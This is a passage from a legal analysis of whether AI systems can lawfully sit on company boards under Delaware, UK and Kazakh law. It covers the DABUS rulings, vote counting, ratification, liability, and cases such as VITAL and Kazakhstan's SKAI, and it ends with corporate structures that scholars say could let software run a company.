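The US Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual" but does not define that word. The judges began with a 2012 Supreme Court decision that "individual" in a federal statute means a human being unless Congress indicated otherwise, and they found no such indication. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself" or "herself" but never "itself", and it requires inventors to swear that they believe the invention is theirs. Thaler had to make that statement on DABUS's behalf. He also argued that patents for AI inventions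 would encourage innovation, but the judges would not let a policy argument override clear wording.

Most of this reasoning applies to company statutes that require directors to be "individuals", as Massachusetts law does. A state court need not follow a federal court's reading of a federal statute, but it would have little reason to differ. Delaware's phrase, "natural persons", is even clearer, since the Federal Circuit used it to explain what "individuals" means. Thaler also pointed out that South Africa had granted patents naming DABUS, but the judges gave this no weight because the South African office was not interpreting the American statute. For the same reason, a foreign registry's listing of an AI system as a director would not help a Delaware company.

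The British case is a better guide to statutes that use neither phrase. The UK's Patents Act 1977 defines an inventor only as the "actual deviser" of an invention. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court read the Act as a whole and ruled against DABUS. A US federal appeals court took a similar approach to copyright, requiring a human author even though the Copyright Act does not define "author", according to *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a note by the law firm Knobbe Martens. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

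The British ruling applies only partly to company law. An inventor must be human, but a British company can currently have another company as a director, so a judge could not reason that every director must be human. The finding that DABUS is not a person of any kind, natural or legal, does carry over. Thaler did not dispute this, so the court did not have to resolve any argument about it.

The definition of "person" in section 203 of the Delaware Code, on takeovers, applies only to that section. A lawyer could cite it to argue for a wider meaning because it includes any "other entity", but those words end a list of individuals, corporations, partnerships and associations, all of which are humans or organisations that humans form.

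A company with an AI system on its board may have issued shares, borrowed money and sold a building before anyone objects to the appointment. Patent law is not a useful guide to the consequences of an invalid appointment, because a patent application without a valid inventor fails and usually little else depends on it.

### Is the appointment void, and who holds the seat?

Section 141(b) of the Delaware statute requires directors to be human but does not state what happens if a company elects something else. Some American bills on AI would fill this gap by declaring the appointment void. Delaware's courts have traditionally been strict about breaches of the corporation statute. Delaware Lawyer (2020) quotes the official explanation of a later reform, which describes earlier rulings that acts that breached the statute were void and could not be ratified later. A court would therefore very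 probably treat the AI system's election as void from the start.

If shareholders elected an AI system to replace a director whose term had ended, that director may still be on the board. Under the Delaware Code, directors stay in office until they resign, shareholders remove them, or a successor is "elected and qualified", and an AI system cannot qualify. The board may therefore have been meeting without one of its members. If the previous director resigned, or the company created an extra seat for the AI system, the seat is vacant.

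The UK's *Companies Act 2006* is more explicit about void appointments, but only those of people. It makes void the appointment of anyone under 16 or disqualified from being a director, but preserves that person's liability for anything they did while purporting to act as one. These provisions do not mention AI systems because they all concern the appointment of a "person". A British court would probably find that the company had appointed nobody, so there would be no appointed person whose liability the Act could preserve.

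### Counting the votes again

If the AI system was never a director, its attendance and votes don't count. Its seat still affects the quorum, because Delaware's default quorum is a majority of the total number of directors. A 2020 case about Applied Energetics established that this total includes empty seats.

Applied Energetics had three seats on its board, but by February 2016 George Farley was the only director left. According to the Delaware Courts judgment, he issued 25 million shares to himself and approved his own pay of $150,000 a year. Two law firms gave opinions supporting the share issues, and neither questioned whether he could act alone. In 2020 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held that he could not. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery clarifies scope of the court's power to validate* (2020) explains that a three-seat board needed two directors for a quorum.

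The court also rejected Farley's argument that he had acted by written consent instead of at a meeting. McLaughlin and McGovern (2020), in *Corporate Litigation*, explain that directors can act by written consent only when they could have held a valid meeting. As the sole remaining director, Farley could only fill the vacancies. A company with one human and two AI systems on a three-seat board would be in the same position.

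Suppose a Delaware corporation has seven board seats and appoints humans to six and an AI system to the seventh. The seventh seat is legally vacant. The quorum is four, each director has one vote, and a motion passes if a majority of the directors present vote for it.

| Who attends | Result in the minutes | Votes that count | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six humans and the AI system | Passed, 4 to 3 | 3 for, 3 against | Fails |
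| Three humans and the AI system | Passed, 4 to 0 | None, because only three directors are present | No valid decision |
| Six humans and the AI system | Passed, 7 to 0 | 6 for, 0 against | Passes |
| Five humans and the AI system | Failed, 3 to 3 | 3 for, 2 against | Passes |

At the first meeting, the six human directors split evenly on whether to sell the company's warehouse, and the AI system votes for the sale. Its vote doesn't count because it isn't legally a director, so the motion has three votes and needs four. If the company sells the warehouse anyway, it does so without the board's approval.

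The second meeting fails because it lacks a quorum. The three humans agree, but they need a fourth director, and the AI system cannot be one. The company could have avoided this by setting a lower quorum in its bylaws. Delaware allows a quorum as low as one third of the seats, which on this board means three directors.

The unanimous decision stands, because six votes remain without the AI system's. Counting the AI system's vote can also make a motion appear to fail. At the last meeting, the AI system votes against, the minutes record a tie, and everyone leaves believing that the motion failed. But three of the five directors present voted in favour, so on a literal reading of the statute the board approved it.

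### Repairing a decision in Delaware

The human directors can meet again without the AI system and hold a proper vote. That is enough for many decisions, but a new vote takes effect only from the date it is held. If the company issued shares a year ago and investors have since traded them, it needs a remedy that applies retroactively.

Section 204 of the Delaware Code, *Ratification of defective corporate acts and stock* (2024), lets a company ratify a defective corporate act. The board passes a resolution that identifies the act, gives its date, explains what was wrong with its authorisation and approves the ratification. Shareholders must also approve if the original act needed their vote. The law then treats the act as valid from its original date. The company must notify its shareholders, who generally have 120 days to challenge the ratification in court.

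The board must follow at least the quorum and voting rules that apply to the kind of decision it is ratifying. The second meeting in the example is therefore easy to repair, because four or more directors can meet and a majority of them can ratify what the three tried to do. The tied vote is harder to repair, because if the directors still disagree, the ratification will also fail by 3 to 3.

They may not be able to break the deadlock by appointing a seventh director either. By default, section 223, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets a majority of the directors in office fill a vacancy, which here means four of the six. Reder (2021), in *Chancery Court Employs Context-Driven Analysis in Adopting Nuanced Interpretations of DGCL Provisions*, describes a ruling that directors too few for a quorum may fill existing vacancies but may not enlarge the board and fill the new seat. The shareholders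 may have to settle the matter, as at Applied Energetics, where holders of 58% of the shares removed Farley and elected three new directors.

The other route is section 205, which lets the company, a director or a shareholder ask the Court of Chancery to validate a defective act. According to the text on FindLaw, the court may consider, among other things, whether the board believed it was following the law, whether the company has treated the act as valid, and who would be harmed if the court validated the act or refused to. A board that honestly misunderstood the rule has a better case than one whose lawyers had warned it about section 141(b). In the Applied Energetics case, the court held that Farley's acts were invalid but left open whether it could validate them, according to National Law Review's *Chancery Court Holds Under-Manned Board's Acts Were Invalid*.

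Section 205 might in theory allow a court to validate the warehouse sale, since the statute's definition of a defective act covers something the company did without the board approval it needed. Farley had no fellow directors who opposed him, but in the example three directors voted against the sale, and validating it would give the other three the outcome they wanted. A court might do this to protect an innocent buyer, but would have much less reason to if the dispute were only among the directors.

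A company might also try to ratify the AI system's appointment, because section 204 covers void elections of directors. This would probably fail, though no court has decided the point. Faegre Drinker's *Ratification of Defective Corporate Acts* (2024), a law firm guide, describes the procedure as one for acts that were within a corporation's powers but improperly authorised. Making software a director is not within those powers. Even if a court disagreed, ratification would not make the AI system a natural person.

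### Repairing a decision in the United Kingdom

British companies set their own rules for board votes in their articles of association. If this board's articles match the Delaware example, the tied motion again fails and the meeting of three again has no quorum.

Section 161 of the Companies Act makes the acts of "a person acting as a director" valid even if someone later discovers that the appointment was defective, or that the director was disqualified or had no right to vote. In the insolvency case *Sprout Land Holdings Ltd*, a judge considered whether the section could validate an appointment of administrators when the company had not followed the rules for appointing its directors.

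Section 161 would not help with the AI system's vote, because an AI system is not a person. The section also requires that the defect be discovered "afterwards", and directors who knowingly gave a seat to software could hardly claim to have found out later that it was not human. The motion therefore fails, whereas the 4 to 3 decision might stand if the seventh director were a human with a disqualification that nobody on the board knew about, because section 161 could preserve that person's vote.

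Section 40 of the *Companies Act 2006* separately protects outsiders. A person who deals with a company in good faith can treat the directors' power to bind it as free of any limit in the company's constitution. The outsider does not have to check for such limits, and the law presumes good faith unless someone proves otherwise. The voting and quorum rules that the board broke are in the company's articles, which are part of its constitution, so the buyer of the warehouse might keep it.

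The section's reach is less certain when the board's own procedure went wrong. Humphreys' *No Validation of Director's Act* reports a case on an earlier version of the rule, in which Lord Justice Robert Walker thought the rule could apply to a genuine decision by people with substantial grounds for claiming to be the board, despite procedural irregularities. Six properly appointed humans who had miscounted their votes would fit that description well. But he was partly dissenting, and the case did not involve an AI system. A buyer who had read about the AI director in a press release might also face questions about good faith, although the buyer could know about the AI director without knowing that its vote decided the sale.

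### Could the AI system be a de facto or shadow director?

The British definitions of de facto director and shadow director cover only a "person". An AI system therefore seems unable to be a de facto director, even if its view prevailed at every meeting, or a shadow director, even if the humans were accustomed to following its instructions.

No British court has decided whether an AI system can be a de facto or shadow director. A court could interpret "person" broadly enough to include one, but the Thaler ruling weighs strongly against this. It would also achieve very little, because the law recognises these kinds of director so that a company, its liquidator or the state can act against whoever was really in charge, and they would gain nothing from acting against software.

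### Who is liable?

The human directors are the most likely to be sued. Appointing an AI system does not reduce their duties or let them share the blame with it. Business Law Today warns that a Delaware board that relied solely on AI for its decisions would be making a "prohibited delegation" of its duties. British directors would be bound by their duty to exercise independent judgment.

Directors can be liable for a decision whether or not it is valid. The 6 to 0 vote is valid, but if all six humans voted as the AI system recommended without considering the matter, the company may have a claim against them for any loss. After the tied vote, the three who supported the sale may be liable if they carelessly let it go ahead without a majority. The three who opposed it may be liable too if they knew the company was acting on an invalid decision and did not respond. The claimant must prove a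 breach of duty and, for compensation, usually a loss that resulted from it. Delaware lets a corporation's founding document exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

Someone who configured or instructed the AI system could be liable too. Suppose the largest shareholder of a British company sets the system's objectives, tells it how to vote, and knows that the human directors always follow it. The shareholder may be a shadow director, because the directors are acting on the shareholder's instructions even though these reach them through software. Controlling only one vote in seven would not be enough if the other directors decided independently.

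The operator of an AI system could not easily use the argument that succeeded for Michael Holland, which was that he had acted only for Paycheck, the company that held the board seat. An AI system is not a separate legal person, so its operator cannot claim to have acted as its representative. An operator who works for a software supplier might claim to have acted for the supplier, which is a separate legal person. No court has considered either argument.

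Delaware's corporation statute has no category of shadow director, but it recognises controlling stockholders. These include anyone with a majority of the votes, and some holders of at least a third of the votes who also have power over the company's management. A controlling stockholder who used an AI system to benefit at the company's expense could be liable for disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit, but not for mere carelessness. The statute also preserves claims against anyone who knowingly helps a director breach a duty.

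An ordinary supplier does not become a director by selling a company an AI system, even if the company gives the system a board seat. If the system is defective, the company's claim against the supplier would normally be under the contract of sale or in negligence.

The company remains liable to outsiders for its contracts and wrongs. If it injures a customer while carrying out an invalid board decision, the customer does not have to show that the vote was properly counted. The company pays compensation and may then try to recover the money from its human directors.

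## What happened when companies announced AI board members?

In September 2025 Kazakhstan's government elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of the state investment fund Samruk-Kazyna. The board then had six human directors, much like the one in the earlier Delaware example, and the fund later reported that SKAI had been voting. No other well-known case went this far. Most of the companies gave software an advisory role, a management title or an observer's place, and VITAL, the oldest example, probably never had a vote.

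### VITAL at Deep Knowledge Ventures

Deep Knowledge Ventures was a Hong Kong venture capital firm that invested in regenerative medicine and treatments for age-related disease. In May 2014 it announced that VITAL had joined its board as an "equal member", according to Gizmodo's *Venture Capital Firm Appoints Machine Intelligence As Board Member*. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that VITAL would be the sixth member and vote on investments like the other five.

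VITAL stands for Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences. The British company Aging Analytics developed the program and licensed it to the firm. VITAL scanned data on life science companies, including their finances, clinical trials, intellectual property and earlier funding rounds, and used machine learning to predict which would be good investments. Dmitry Kaminskiy, a senior partner, wanted it to automate much of the due diligence, the checks an investor makes before putting money into a company. The firm also planned to enter data on companies it was considering and compare their results with those of the investments it had chosen.

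By the time of the announcement, the firm had used VITAL in its decisions to invest in two companies, InSilico Medicine and Pathway Pharmaceuticals. InSilico, based in Baltimore, used computers to look for drugs against ageing. Its partner Pathway made software that helped to select cancer treatments. Even so, the firm's Charles Groome told Business Insider that VITAL was "not what you'd call AI at this stage".

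Later accounts often describe VITAL as an observer. Business Law Today states that it "was not a voting member" but gives no source. The best evidence is an interview that Kaminskiy, a partner at the firm, gave to the news site BetaBeat in 2014 and that Gizmodo reprinted. He said the investors would begin by discussing VITAL's analysis and would make no investment decision before they had it. They called VITAL an equal member, he said, because they would probably treat its analysis as the most important opinion. When the interviewer asked whether a group of humans and one computer would sit around a table, Kaminskiy replied, "No, don't take it literally."

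Gizmodo also reported that the firm expected to give the software an equal vote "eventually", which implies that it did not have one yet. Business Insider reported that VITAL could vote, but this was the reporter's wording. The article quoted Groome as saying that the goal was to draw attention to "developing it as an independent decision maker", which describes a plan. VITAL therefore probably had no vote when the firm announced its appointment.

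Even calling VITAL an observer may overstate its role, because an observer listens to the discussion, whereas VITAL supplied an analysis that the investors had agreed to read before they decided. A board can agree to read any report before deciding without making the report's author a director. VITAL could not have been a director in Hong Kong anyway, because it was neither a human nor a company.

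The original claim continued to circulate after the firm explained it. In 2025 Fergana News, a website that covers Central Asia, still described VITAL as having the right to vote on investments alongside the other board members.

### Executives, advisers and observers

Several later announcements concerned posts outside the board. Fergana News reports that in October 2016 the Finnish IT company Tieto appointed an AI system called Alicia T. to the leadership of its new data business. That business was a division of Tieto, and a division has no directors in the legal sense. Even if Alicia T. could vote in the division's management meetings, its vote had no standing in company law, and Tieto's directors could overrule the division's managers.

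In 2022 NetDragon, a Chinese games company, named a "virtual" manager called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. The company described the system as a source of data and analysis for daily operations. A chief executive is an officer rather than a director, so the appointment did not give Tang Yu a vote on any board.

International Holding Company (IHC), an investment group in Abu Dhabi, was more careful with its wording. In 2024 it created what its announcement, quoted by Ospanov, called "a new Board Observer position" for an AI system named Aiden Insight. The system, developed by the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, follows board discussions live, identifies the main themes and offers data and recommendations, but has no vote. In 2025 IHC introduced a second version that runs on its own computers, with a live news feed and tools for looking up financial figures and analysing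 all of the group's assets.

Calling Aiden Insight an observer avoids the eligibility problem but does not limit the system's influence on the directors. Software that comments during a debate may well affect the result more than a silent human observer would, and more than VITAL's advance reports did.

The United Arab Emirates has applied a similar idea across its public sector. In 2025 it announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies and state companies from January 2026. Here too, the legally important word is "advisory", although "member" sounds more impressive.

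In 2026 Lloyds Banking Group, one of Britain's largest banks, introduced an AI assistant for its board. Legally, the assistant is just another source of advice for the directors.

Fergana News mentions two more advisory cases. In 2024 Realbotix, an American maker of humanoid robots, appointed one of its robots, Arya, as an adviser to its board. In 2025 the Russian company Komanda.AI introduced what it called the world's first fully virtual board of directors, a consulting service that offers strategic guidance to other companies.

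According to Harvard Business Review, which Ospanov cites, boards mainly use AI to assist individual directors or to advise the whole board. Every case since VITAL fits that description except SKAI and two management appointments, Alicia T. and Tang Yu.

### How SKAI joined Samruk-Kazyna's board

Samruk-Kazyna holds the Kazakh state's stakes in many of the country's largest businesses, including the oil company KazMunayGas, the uranium producer Kazatomprom, the airline Air Astana and the national railway. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev put its assets at $96 billion in December 2026. The government owns all of the fund's shares and elects its directors, and the prime minister chairs the board.

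On 25 September 2025 the government removed Kanat Sharlapayev, a presidential aide, from the board. KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025), a notice from the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange, reported that six directors remained. The next day the government elected SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence). According to Ospanov, the fund's notice to the exchange described SKAI as an independent director, meaning one with no ties to the company's management or main owner that could affect their judgment.

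The fund presented SKAI to Tokayev at a technology forum in Astana on 2 October. Its announcement, Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), described the system as a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights. Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, called the appointment a "quantum leap" and said that technology and people were starting to make decisions together. The fund may have regarded the appointment as a trial from the beginning, since Khodjayev (2025) reported in *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights* that SKAI would attend its first meeting "under a testing regime".

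SKAI is built on Alem LLM, a Kazakh large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text). It runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's group, and has no access to the open internet. The fund gave it the board's documents from 2008 onwards. According to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the system can analyse financial, operational and market data, forecast risks and produce "recommendations and decisions" on each agenda item. The government expects this to reduce the influence of "human factors" and make the fund's governance more transparent.

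The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko was sceptical about both aims. He told Fergana News that SKAI had only one vote, that people would write its prompts (the instructions given to a language model), and that the public would never learn their wording. IT specialists who spoke to the site dismissed the appointment as a publicity stunt, although one thought the system could be useful if the fund trained it on well-organised data.

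### What SKAI did at board meetings

At SKAI's first board meeting, in October 2025, the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. The government's account records no votes. SKAI reported that purchases from Kazakh manufacturers had risen 75% from a year earlier to 721 billion tenge, and forecast that the fund would comfortably exceed its purchasing plan for the year because of a locomotive order.

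A finance or purchasing manager would normally give this kind of report, and a human director would normally be expected to question it. At least one of the published figures needed questioning. The government reported 7,227 contracts with 497 producers for 2025, but only 414 contracts with 516 producers for the same months of 2024. It is hard to explain why there would be fewer contracts than producers unless many contracts had several suppliers, so the 414 may be a mistake. It is unclear from the government's account whether the figure came from SKAI or from whoever wrote the press release.

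In January 2026 the fund's managing director for digitalisation told a government briefing that SKAI had taken part in six meetings, each with three to seven agenda items, BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына* reported. SKAI had produced an opinion on each item and voted on that basis. It had voted in favour of practically every item, as had the other directors.

By those numbers, SKAI voted on between 18 and 42 items. "Practically" suggests an exception or two, but the report gives no example. Without a recorded disagreement and the reasons on each side, it is hard to tell whether SKAI had any effect on the board's decisions. Directors of large companies often vote unanimously because management has usually dealt with objections before a proposal reaches the board, so agreement alone does not show that SKAI's analysis was poor or that the humans were following it.

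*Board of Directors and its Committees*, in Samruk-Kazyna's annual report, shows that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held between its election and the end of 2025. The board decides by simple majority, so with six human directors, SKAI's vote could settle a matter only if the humans split three to three. A seventh human, Yerbolat Dossayev of the presidential administration, joined on 20 December. After that, if everyone voted, SKAI could turn a four-to-three decision among the humans into a tie. Nothing published so far suggests that either happened.

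SKAI did not join the fund's audit committee, which only independent directors may sit on, or its nomination and pay committee. At the end of 2025, each committee had three members, all human. These committees do much of the detailed checking that companies appoint independent directors to do.

### The minority shareholders' complaint

The Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders (QAMS) made the first public challenge. It wrote to the fund to question the appointment and asked the country's financial regulator to explain the law.

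The fund relied on its own special statute, the Law on the National Welfare Fund. Article 8(1) provides that the board "shall consist of the chairperson and members elected by the Fund's sole shareholder". On this argument, the government, as sole shareholder, elected SKAI, and the statute requires nothing more.

Ospanov answers that article 8(1) specifies who elects the directors but not who is eligible. Under the same statute, the general law on joint-stock companies applies to the fund unless the statute provides otherwise, and the general law requires every board member to be a natural person. If election by the government were the only condition, as the fund's reading implies, the government could also elect a company to the board, which Kazakhstan's general company law does not allow.

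The regulator reached the same conclusion. On 15 January 2026, TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reported the regulator's reply, which QAMS had published. The regulator called the natural-person requirement mandatory and said it applied equally to all joint-stock companies, regardless of who owned them or whether the state held shares. This undermines most of the fund's argument, which depended on the fund being a special case.

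The reply raised two further problems. The fund's corporate governance code had no provisions on AI, and in the regulator's view, an independent director must be a natural person with professional judgment, personal and fiduciary responsibility (the duty to put the company's interests first), and no conflict of interest.

Apart from its other difficulties, SKAI has a conflict of interest. An independent director is supposed to check the fund's managers, among others, yet the fund set the system up and a company in its group supplies the computer. The Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns the language model, and the prime minister, who leads the government, chairs the board. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* also describes plans for a single "SKAI assistant" to help with purchasing, finance, investment and legal work throughout the group. A person who got their job, office and training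 from the fund and its owner would have trouble qualifying as independent.

QAMS said the regulator's reply fully confirmed its concerns and that it had also asked the Prosecutor General for a legal assessment. The reply explained the law but did not remove SKAI from the board or cancel any decision, and no court is known to have ruled on the appointment.

### Who could challenge the board's decisions?

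A board can break the law for a long time if nobody entitled to sue has a reason to. According to Ospanov's summary, Article 58 of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies lets two groups challenge a board's decision in court.

The first is board members who missed the meeting or voted against the decision, who can sue if the board broke the procedures in the law or the company's charter. At least one Samruk-Kazyna board member, Dossayev, may have qualified. Dossayev missed all three meetings between joining the board and the end of 2025. SKAI missed only one meeting in total, so it must have taken part in at least two of those three. But Dossayev was a senior official of the state that had appointed SKAI, and left the board in March 2026. There is no sign of a lawsuit.

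The other group is shareholders, who can challenge an unlawful decision that harms the company's rights or legitimate interests or their own. Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder is the government, which would have to complain about its own appointment. The members of QAMS cannot use this right against the fund's board because none of them can own shares in the fund. Owning shares in a company below the fund, such as Air Astana, does not give a private investor standing to challenge the fund board's decisions.

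Those investors can still be affected, because the fund's board decides on large borrowings and on buying and selling stakes in other companies, and sets the terms on which group companies sell shares on stock markets. Ospanov therefore advises investors who do business with the group to get a written promise of compensation in case a court cancels a decision because of SKAI's part in it. He suggests that buyers of the group's securities could ask the authorities to confirm formally that such decisions are lawful.

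Ospanov also asks how SKAI would vote when the board decides by absentee ballot, without a meeting. Such a decision is valid only if enough ballots arrive on time to make a quorum. If a staff member signs SKAI's ballot, this may count as delegation, which the law forbids, but an unsigned ballot may not count as a ballot at all.

This was already a practical question when Ospanov raised it. The fund held 21 board meetings in 2025, 16 by absentee vote and five in person, so at least one of SKAI's six meetings must have been by absentee ballot. Somebody presumably submitted that ballot, but the annual report does not explain who or how.

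The decisions themselves look fairly safe. Five human directors took part in all 21 meetings. That is more than half the board with or without SKAI, so the humans had a quorum on their own unless the charter sets a higher one. If they agreed on nearly everything, as the fund's account suggests, removing SKAI's vote changes few results or none. A close vote would be much more vulnerable, as would a decision the humans had left to the software.

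### From independent director to pilot member

The fund's descriptions of SKAI became more modest during 2026. Its annual report for 2025 gives four humans the title "Independent Director" and lists SKAI only as a "Member of the Board of Directors". Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, a chapter of the fund's sustainability report, also counts eight members, including four independent directors, who are all human. Another chapter, Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*, describes SKAI as a platform that the fund has "used in the work of the Board of Directors".

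In June 2026 the national railway, which Samruk-Kazyna wholly owns, published a draft of the investor document it needed to list its shares in Hong Kong. The draft contains the most careful description of SKAI's position. Its section *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* names the prime minister, the fund's chief executive, four independent directors and SKAI as the members of the fund's board, and describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis", appointed to improve transparency and decision-making. The railway had a particular reason to be accurate, because the fund's board decides the terms of share sales by companies in the group.

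Khodjayev's report of a "testing regime" shows that the idea of a trial was older than the dispute, so the regulator's reply may not have forced the fund to retreat, even though the timing fits. The new wording does not solve the legal problem, because Article 54(1) covers every board member, independent or otherwise, and the regulator mentioned no exception for pilots in its reply. To comply, the fund would have to stop calling SKAI a member and stop counting its vote. It could then keep using the software as an adviser or observer, much as IHC uses Aiden Insight.

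It had not done so by the summer. In May 2026, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) announced the election of a new human director and stated that the board now consisted of "eight people". The board had seven human members, so that count included SKAI. In late August, a page on the fund's website, also titled *Board of Directors*, still listed SKAI as a member.

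### SKAI after the change of leadership

In early November 2026 the board met to review another nine months of results. *Бектенов провел заседание Совета директоров «Самрук-Қазына»* (2026), a Kazpravda.kz newspaper report based on government information, covers many of the same subjects as the account of SKAI's first meeting a year earlier, including purchases from Kazakh producers, but it does not mention SKAI. The system may have stopped taking part, or its presence may no longer have been newsworthy.

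A few days later, on 11 November, the national anti-corruption service detained Zhakupov, who had promoted the appointment, and the head of the national railway, according to Kazpravda.kz's *Назначен председатель правления «Самрук-Қазына»* (2026). Trend's *Former Astana mayor Zhenis Kassymbek takes helm of Samruk-Kazyna* (2026) gives the date as 12 November and reports that investigators suspected the detained executives of corruption offences. None of these reports connects the investigation with SKAI. On 1 December the government appointed Zhenis Kassymbek, then the mayor of Astana, as the fund's new chief executive.

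The change did not by itself affect SKAI's seat. The government elects board members for terms of up to three years, and the chief executive cannot dismiss them. By early December, there was no public report that the government had removed SKAI or confirmed its appointment.

The AI's board seat may not survive the reforms that are now due. In *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, Kemelova (2026) reports that Tokayev criticised the fund's bureaucracy and its "ineffective boards of directors" on the day of Kassymbek's appointment, and gave the government a month to prepare changes. Tokayev also urged the fund to lead in adopting advanced technology, including AI. The government could meet both demands by keeping the software and giving up the seat, although nothing it has published so far commits it to that.

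The corruption case raises doubts about one of the original arguments for SKAI. The fund had promised more transparency, and for at least part of the following year its board included a member that was supposed to be free of human weaknesses. But a system that has only the documents people give it, and votes on the items they put on the agenda, is poorly placed to detect what those people want to hide. Human independent directors have the same problem to some extent, but they can telephone an employee, visit a site or refuse to sign until they get an answer.

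### What the cases have in common

Many of these announcements also served as advertising. Tieto, NetDragon, Realbotix and Komanda.AI are technology companies, G42 makes the system that IHC uses, and Kazakhstan presented SKAI at a forum promoting its plan to become a "fully digital state" within three years. An AI board member attracts far more attention than a new analysis tool, even when it does the same work. Lloyds, which had less reason to impress anyone with its technology, called its system an assistant.

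Some boards may have gone further without telling the public. In November 2026 a head-hunter remarked in *Fortune* that some boards had given a bot a vote, but no board was named, so the claim cannot be checked. It could describe a formal vote like SKAI's, or a chair who asks a chatbot for its opinion before the humans vote. In either case, the bot's vote would not count under any statute that requires human directors.

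SKAI's appointment led to a legal dispute, while the other announcements mostly drew press coverage. Samruk-Kazyna had followed the procedure for appointing a real director. The government elected SKAI, the fund notified the stock exchange, and the annual report lists SKAI's attendance alongside the prime minister's. Deep Knowledge Ventures could explain that its claim shouldn't be taken literally, but Samruk-Kazyna told the exchange and the public that SKAI was a director with a vote.

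The board seat may still be the least important part of the fund's plans for AI. The fund already runs more than 35 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, in areas such as purchasing, finance and investment. It intends to extend them to the companies it owns, and within two years it wants AI to support as many as 70% of decisions. These agents don't need a board vote, and the natural-person requirement doesn't apply to them.

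## Can an AI system run a company without being a director?

An AI system can make most of a company's decisions without holding a seat on its board, and the natural-person requirement applies to those seats. Human directors can delegate the daily work to the system and stay in office, or a founder can choose a legal form that has no board. Most of these arrangements leave at least one human who can overrule the software. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that one of them could leave no human with that power.

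### Human directors, AI operations

A Delaware board may direct a business that others manage, so the simplest arrangement is for the five directors of the bicycle-lock company to let their AI system choose suppliers, set prices and plan production. An order that the software placed would bind the company like any other. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, cites an influential summary of American agency law that treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. So if the system ordered ten thousand padlocks by mistake, the company would be in the same position as if any other tool had failed.

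All five directors remain, with their duties unchanged, and they can switch the system off.

Some human directors exercise very little judgment. In *Algorithmic Entities*, the UCLA law professor LoPucki (2018) describes a market in nominee directors, who hold the post for a fee and do what the client tells them. One sample contract has the director act "only under the express written instructions" of the owner. In 2012 the *Guardian* found two people each listed as a director of more than 4,000 companies. Such obedience conflicts with a director's duties, but LoPucki thinks shareholders regularly and effectively dominate directors anyway.

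Someone could pass an AI system's decisions to a nominee, and the company would still have the human director the law requires. However, LoPucki's evidence comes from nominees who serve human clients. A court can also hold a nominee liable for following instructions.

### An executive's work without the title

Suppose Dana, the lock company's chief executive, retires and the board gives the job to the AI system. States differ on whether an officer must be human, but a Delaware company can avoid the question by leaving the post empty. Under the Delaware Code, a failure to elect officers does not dissolve a corporation "or otherwise affect" it. The company would still need people to sign share certificates and keep the minutes.

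Unlike Dana, who owed the company duties as an officer, the software owes it none. If the year's purchasing goes badly wrong, the company has one fewer person to sue, and any claim for poor management will probably be against the directors.

A rule like Nevada's, which requires every officer to be human, has limited effect because it governs only who holds the office. A human president who approved whatever the software recommended would satisfy it.

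### A Delaware corporation with no board

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company's founding document transfer the board's powers to a "person or persons". That phrase excludes software but arguably includes a limited liability company (LLC). LoPucki tested the provision in 2016 by forming BA 230 Corporation. Under its founding document, the corporation "shall not have a board of directors" and BA 230 LLC will manage it instead.

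Delaware's Secretary of State accepted the filing, and LoPucki concluded that no human has to take part in managing a Delaware corporation. Bayern had thought the natural-person requirement made a corporation without humans impossible. The filing shows only that the registry will accept such a document, which is weaker evidence than a court judgment. But LoPucki also cites several company law scholars who read section 141(a) as making the board optional.

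The section transfers the board's duties along with its powers, so BA 230 LLC would owe those duties. But anyone who sued it could recover only what it owned. Paycheck, the corporate director in the Holland case, posed the same problem.

LoPucki also describes a version with no humans. A founder sets up two corporations, Parent and Subsidiary, and makes each the manager of the other. Subsidiary issues all its shares to Parent, and Parent issues none, which LoPucki believes Delaware allows. One program makes the decisions for both. Some courts have treated the founder of a corporation without shares as its owner, so LoPucki suggests using a founder that is itself a company, which would give up any claim to Parent and then dissolve.

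Each manager in this circle is a legal person, as section 141(a) requires, but it is less clear who acts for either of them. If software produces every signature, a judge might decide that nobody has exercised the board's powers.

States that follow the Model Business Corporation Act offer a similar route. Shareholders can agree to abolish the board, and a sole shareholder, which may itself be a company, can do so alone. Whoever takes over the board's powers has a director's liability for using them.

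### An LLC that follows an AI system

An LLC does not need a special clause to operate without a board. Its owners, called members, manage it themselves or appoint managers under an operating agreement, a contract they usually keep private. Delaware's LLC statute is meant to give "the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract" (quoted in Bayern, 2019, *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*).

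If the lock company were an LLC, its members could agree that the company would buy, sell and hire as the AI system decided. The natural-person requirement for directors would not apply, because there would be no directors. The members could normally change the agreement, though. If there were only one member, that person could overrule the software at any time and take the profits.

### Bayern's company with no members

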